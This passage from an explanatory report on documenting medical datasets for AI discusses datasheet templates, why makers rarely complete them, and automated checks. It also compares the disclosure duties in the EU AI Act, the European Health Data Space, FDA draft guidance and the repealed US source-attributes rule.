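| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 20% | 0 |
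| Medical Segmentation Decathlon (various scans) | 30% | 0 |

The average score for provenance, meaning who made each annotation and how, was 8%. A dataset in VIDS format scores 100% by design. Some points are for following VIDS's own conventions, such as including a marker file, and others are for features that don't suit every dataset. CheXpert loses points because it doesn't outline findings, though its makers set out to label whole X-rays. Even the long written datasheet that Garbin and colleagues published for CheXpert could earn at most half marks under these rules.

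The format alone doesn't explain the low scores, however. Counting only the nine points on provenance, quality and splits, and leaving out the 13 on file structure, image format and annotation files, lowers the average from 29% to 18%. These four collections lack machine-readable records of who labelled what. The scoring doesn't show whether they lack the information altogether.

The template in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* has 55 fields, including the risk of re-identification and the likelihood of particular biases. The paper's two authors searched the hosting sites Kaggle and Hugging Face for a dataset documented well enough to test the template. They found none and used invented datasets instead. They don't report how many datasets they looked at, so their search is a weak basis for estimating how many are documented that well.

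### Why makers don't write datasheets

When the *Healthsheet* team wrote their paper, the generic datasheet had 574 citations, but few of the citing authors had created a datasheet. The interviews suggest this is partly because academic employers reward publications more than shared data. One interviewee wanted promotion committees to count the datasets a researcher has released. Another was willing to write detailed documentation for a major release, provided it didn't become the most time-consuming part of the project.

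Dataset makers may also have reasons to avoid a template's questions. One interviewee imagined someone with a very peculiar dataset who would rather hide that fact than document it. Audits that count blank fields could encourage such evasion, since a vague answer scores better than an honest "we don't know".

The strongest selfish reason to write a datasheet is that it saves time later. One interviewee had received around ten emails a day about where to find things in a dataset. But writing one takes effort up front, most of all for old data. Imanov and colleagues note that adding processing logs to an existing system can be expensive, and they leave measuring the burden to future work.

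Interviewees also mentioned making documentation compulsory, for example by refusing data without a completed form. Experience with Croissant, a format for machine-readable dataset descriptions, suggests that requirements can spread a format quickly. According to *CroissantMiner* (2026), more than 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires it for dataset submissions. Hosting sites probably generated much of this metadata themselves, and *CroissantMiner* still finds a "critical gap" in what it covers. Reinke and colleagues suggest that medical-imaging conferences could also require Croissant or a similar format.

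A requirement at submission also needs a later check. In the competitions that Reinke and colleagues examined, organisers had to submit their plans, including the data licence, for peer review. Only 40% of the reviewed competitions used the licence that the conference chairs had approved.

Guidance from Britain's Medical Research Council and from the British and Australian medical device regulators includes the STANDING Together recommendations, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*. This gives makers a reason to read the recommendations, but it doesn't show how many datasets follow them.

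### Should software fill in a datasheet?

Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to write datasheets by hand because doing so encourages reflection. Alderman and colleagues likewise want their recommendations to prompt inquiry, and they warn against treating them as a checklist. Imanov and colleagues worry more about free text, which is hard to compare between datasets and easily goes out of date. They want software to recheck the fields for each new version and block a release if required information has disappeared. They also suggest that it could fill in some fields from processing logs.

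Much of this disagreement goes away if the maker treats numbers and explanations separately. A program can count missing lactate results by ward more reliably than a person can, and repeat the count after every update. It can calculate kappa from the first readings and confirm that no patient is in both the training and test sets. It can also catch contradictions, such as conflicting licence statements in different places, which Reinke and colleagues found for 20% of the 398 tasks whose licences they could interpret.

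A program can't determine from the files alone why doctors didn't order a test, or what a recipient of the data might know about the patients, so someone at the hospital has to supply those answers. Software that drafted them would be riskier than software that left them blank, because a plausible explanation is hard to tell from a true one. People who rely on public sources can also write plausible but false answers, as the answer about the wrong version of MIMIC shows.

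Automatic checks can even encourage reflection if a person has to explain the results. A dataset maker who sees that one campus is missing far more lactate results than another will probably wonder why, and might never have noticed the difference without the check.

### Do datasheets change what users do?

All 21 people interviewed for *Healthsheet* said they would use such forms if datasets came with them. They expected to learn about a dataset's limits before spending weeks on it. But they were judging a draft the interviewers had just shown them, and people under a deadline may not read what they intended to.

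There is better evidence that writing a datasheet uncovers faults. *Healthsheet* cites BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models. Two researchers wrote a datasheet for it years after its release and found several thousand duplicate books and a heavy skew towards certain genres. Duplicates in a hospital dataset could similarly distort results. Users of a dataset benefit from such checks only if they read the datasheet or the makers correct the data.

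The MIMIC studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed are a reason for caution, since many used diagnosis codes to predict outcomes in the same stay despite clear documentation. Some researchers may have read the documentation and judged the risk acceptable, while others may have missed one fact among hundreds. A direct warning, such as "Do not use these codes to predict anything in the same stay", might work better than an accurate description of the billing process, but the review didn't compare the two.

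Neither the *Healthsheet* team nor Muthu and Shalen tested whether their format changes users' decisions, and Imanov and colleagues list the effect on peer review and reuse as a question for future work. Researchers could test the effect on users' decisions with a simple experiment in which 40 teams receive the chest X-ray dataset with the copied labels. Half would receive only the one-line description of the labels, and the other half would also learn which admission the labels came from and that all of a patient's X-rays share them. The researchers would then count how many teams in each group kept each patient's images in one set, and how many rejected the labels.

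## What do laws and regulators require dataset makers to disclose?

None of the main European or American rules on medical AI yet requires a hospital to publish a datasheet when it releases a research dataset. Two EU laws will require written descriptions of health data, but those requirements don't apply until 2028 and 2029. In the United States, the medical device regulator has issued draft recommendations, and a binding rule that requires software vendors to describe their training data ends on 28 December 2026.

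| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Who discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Adopted; applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 | The company or body that supplies the AI system | Regulators and outside assessors, with less detail for buyers |
| European Health Data Space | In force; the rules on dataset descriptions and labels apply from 26 March 2029 | Hospitals and others that hold health data | A national access body, which publishes the descriptions |
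| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Device makers | The FDA, with a summary for the public |
| US "source attributes" | In force until 28 December 2026; repeal adopted | Vendors of certified record software | Hospitals and clinicians who use the software |

### What the AI Act asks about data

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This covers most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients.

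Article 10 deals with the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must have suitable practices for:

- the origin of the data, how somebody collected them and, for personal data, the original purpose;
- preparation, including annotation, labelling and cleaning;
- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
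- the availability, quantity and suitability of the data;
- possible biases, and measures to detect and reduce them;
- gaps or shortcomings that would prevent compliance, and ways to address them.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose.

The item on assumptions is especially useful for clinical labels. If a company trained a pneumonia detector on the 40,000 hospital stays in the invented example, it would have to state its assumption that a billing code represents pneumonia. An assessor could then ask how often that is true. The generic datasheet has no equivalent question.

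The demand for completeness fits clinical records less well. Lactate is blank for most of those stays, and a company that filled every blank with the median would have a more complete but less accurate table. A company could argue from the words "for the intended purpose" that such blanks should stay, but it would need to know why the values are missing.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires a system's technical file to include what it calls "datasheets", which describe the training data, where they came from, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them. The provider must write this file before selling the system and show it to regulators on request. Buyers get instructions for use, which cover the datasets only where appropriate, and the public has no right to see the file.

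### Whom the AI Act binds

The duty falls on the AI system's provider, who may have had no part in making the dataset. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a system for its own wards can meet this definition, but one that only releases data for others to use does not.

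The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research and development before a system reaches the market. An academic team could therefore publish the chest X-rays with the copied labels without breaking Article 10. If a company later trained a commercial device on the dataset, the company would be responsible for documenting the labels. It would need information about them from the dataset's makers, who might have moved on to other work or never recorded it.

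### Later dates, and a possible way out for medical devices

The original timetable, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, would have applied these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed that timetable. The EU's official record lists it as published on 24 July 2026 and in force. This regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

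*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. The stand-alone list includes software that triages emergency patients. A system already on sale when its date arrives is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

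The amended Act may also require less of medical devices than Article 10 now does. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas, including those on data. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the sectors concerned. However, the device regulations have no provision devoted to training data, so it is hard to see what would count as equivalent to Article 10.

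In December 2025, the European Commission made a separate proposal that goes further. It would revise the device regulations and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Osborne Clarke, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 10 is not among them. Any duties on training data would then have to come through device law.

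### The European Health Data Space label

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) binds organisations that hold health data. It is meant to let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to reuse health data held anywhere in the EU. Each country sets up a health data access body to decide on applications. The duties cover hospitals, registries and many companies, but not individual researchers or, in general, firms with fewer than ten employees.

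A data holder must send the access body a description of each dataset's source, scope, main characteristics and conditions of access, and check at least once a year that the description is still accurate. The access body publishes these descriptions in a catalogue that people and software can search. The Commission must set the minimum content of the descriptions in more detail by 26 March 2027.

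The regulation also creates a "data quality and utility label". It is compulsory for datasets collected and processed with public funding, and optional for others. How many hospital datasets need one will depend on how broadly regulators interpret public funding, since taxes or compulsory insurance pay for most hospital care in Europe. Where applicable, the label covers six subjects:

| Subject | What it includes |
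|---|---|
| Documentation | Data dictionary, formats, standards and source of the data |
| Technical quality | Completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency |
| Quality management | How mature the holder's processes are, including audits and checks for bias |
| Coverage | Period, population, how representative it is, and how long a person typically stays in the data |
| Access | Delay between collection and entry into the dataset, and time needed to supply the data |
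| Modifications | Merging, additions and links with other datasets |

The holder must give the access body enough documents to verify the label, and the access body can revoke the label if it turns out to be wrong. None of the voluntary templates gives an outside authority that power.

The coverage items are the most helpful for clinical data. The average time a person stays in a dataset roughly indicates how many later deaths and readmissions it could miss. The timing items are easy to misread. Every laboratory result might take three months to enter the dataset, while doctors on the ward saw each one within an hour. A developer needs the second figure to know which results a model could use.

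The label has no item on how people or programs assigned diagnoses, or on de-identification, although access bodies normally provide anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if the applicant needs them. When the access body removes identifiers itself, the holder's label describes the data before that step. Someone who receives data with shifted dates would need a separate explanation from the access body.

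Most of these duties apply from 26 March 2029. Some kinds of data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials, follow in 2031.

### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It does not regulate administrative tools or certain software that supports doctors' decisions.

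In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit. It recommends that they describe how and where they collected their data, the data's limitations, and how they kept test data independent of development data.

The guidance is most detailed on the "reference standard", the answer against which a maker tests a device. Makers should explain how they established it and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied it, the FDA also asks for their instructions, how the maker combined or adjudicated their answers, and how much the answers varied between clinicians and between repeated assessments by the same clinician. A maker that wrote only "a senior radiologist resolved disagreements" would omit most of this information.

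Such guidance does not bind companies, even when final, but a company that ignores it risks questions from reviewers and a delay. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes developers as "encouraged – and increasingly expected" to test performance across representative populations and address bias early. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, which covers documents it intends to publish if resources permit.

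The draft recommends that device makers include some information about their data in the device's labelling and public summary, but only the FDA receives the full account. A hospital that releases a research dataset has no duty under the guidance. As in Europe, the hospital would hear about these questions from a company that wanted to use its data.

### American source attributes and their repeal

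The American rule on source attributes differed in that its disclosures went to the software's users. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to ONC's figures in the Federal Register (2025).

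Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These cover its makers and funders, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and upkeep, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC also called this disclosure a "model card". Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of the certified software, so it didn't cover a hospital that built its own model.

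The facts vendors had to disclose about training data included the criteria for choosing patients, how representative the patients were, and how relevant the data were to the place of use. Vendors also had to state whether a tool used demographic and social variables, such as race, as inputs, but they did not have to list treatment orders. A vendor could therefore have complied without disclosing that its sepsis score rose when doctors ordered antibiotics, as the score from the first version of Epic's model did.

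ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025 and confirmed this in October 2026. The new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC wanted to delete 34 of its 60 certification criteria and deleted only 14, but it still dropped the source attribute requirement.

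### What the four rules leave out

This table gives the closest requirement in each rule to the matters that generic datasheets handle poorly.

| Matter | AI Act | Health Data Space label | FDA draft | US source attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Data preparation in general | No item | Data processing in general | No item |
| Label origin | Labelling procedure; what the data are assumed to measure | Source of the data in general | Reference standard, disputes and uncertainty | Meaning of the tool's output, but not the source of its labels |
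| Timing | Suitability for the intended purpose | Period, timeliness, delay before data enter the dataset | Data collection in general | Relevance of the data to the place of use |
| Missingness | Gaps and completeness | Completeness | Limitations and quality checks | No item |

A regulator who knew what to look for could use the general items to ask about almost anything, but someone completing the documents could satisfy each item with a sentence. Timing is the clearest gap, as in the voluntary templates. The makers of the chest X-ray dataset could fill in the European label truthfully without mentioning that most of the dataset's labels came from a different hospital admission.

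### The case against mandatory disclosure

ONC gave its reasons for the repeal in the Federal Register. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. ONC also had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. When it introduced the rule, ONC estimated that better sepsis prediction alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had since found no evidence of such benefits.

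The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record software, made another complaint. In a letter that ONC quotes, the association said it was "simply unacceptable" to impose strict rules on certified software but not on other technology companies in the same field. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike. After the final rule, the association welcomed several changes but did not mention source attributes by name.

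Politics also played a part. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, and a new order required agencies to review actions taken under the revoked one. ONC had first proposed source attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but it accepted that the attributes and the order had similar aims.

There is little evidence for or against the benefits of disclosure. ONC made its proposal less than a year after the requirement began, which left little time to publish research on it. A hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading its model card would have had no reason to announce this. But supporters haven't produced a study in which the disclosures changed what hospitals bought or how patients fared, and ONC's $3 billion figure was a forecast.

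The cost of model cards is equally uncertain. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's headline is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. It covers all the deleted and revised criteria, so it can't be used as the cost of model cards alone. Smaller companies probably bear a heavier burden relative to their size, which is why the AI Act lets them submit simplified technical documents.

Both European laws protect trade secrets, which ONC did not include among its reasons in the proposal. Under the AI Act, regulators must keep the information they obtain confidential. Under the Health Data Space, a data holder can tell the access body which data contain trade secrets, and the body must refuse access if no safeguard would be enough to protect them. The concern is stronger for a detailed labelling manual, which may have taken years to develop, than for the rate at which two radiologists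 disagreed, which would help a rival little.

Disclosure can also threaten privacy. HIPAA forbids a hospital from revealing how to reverse any code that links de-identified records to its patients. A datasheet can state that each patient's dates moved by up to 26 weeks, but it must not include the individual offsets. The maker should also combine small groups in tables, because if a table lists one patient over 90 with tuberculosis at the south campus, a neighbour may recognise them.

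### The case for it

Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters on the American proposal opposed dropping source attributes. Some objected that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. A busy doctor may never open a model card, but the people who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software have more time and a direct use for it. They can ask for the information before a tool goes live, and later compare the vendor's claims with the tool's actual performance.

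This answers ONC's argument about busy clinicians, but it doesn't show that many hospitals have such teams or that the teams read the cards. ONC said it knew of no administrator who had used the cards either.

The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal whether a tool may produce biased or incorrect results, for instance by describing the kinds of patients in its training data. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* argues that without documents on a dataset's origin and quality, it is hard to assess who is liable when a system causes harm, and users of the data have no evidence that they complied with the law.

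Nonalgorithmic also cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The public learned about problems in the pilot because the government had kept records, which were later released through a lawsuit. The pilot is good evidence for checking what a system does in use, but weaker evidence for dataset disclosure, because a description of the training data would not have included either percentage.

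The complaint about unequal treatment could equally justify extending the duty to other companies. ONC can't do that alone, so the change would require a law from Congress or action by several agencies.

### What a buyer can still ask for

After 28 December, an American hospital can still demand the same facts in its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. But a contract that only copied the old list would also copy its gaps. An invented clause could add the missing questions:

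"For each version of the tool, the supplier will state:

- how it or its data provider de-identified the training and test data, and which dates, ages or words this changed;
- who or what produced the labels, with the code list or the rule for settling disagreements, and how often a check found them wrong;
- when each input and each label became available in the original hospital's record;
- what a blank meant in the training data, and what the tool does when our own value is blank."

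A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one vendor's software has much less bargaining power and would have gained more from a rule that applied to every customer.
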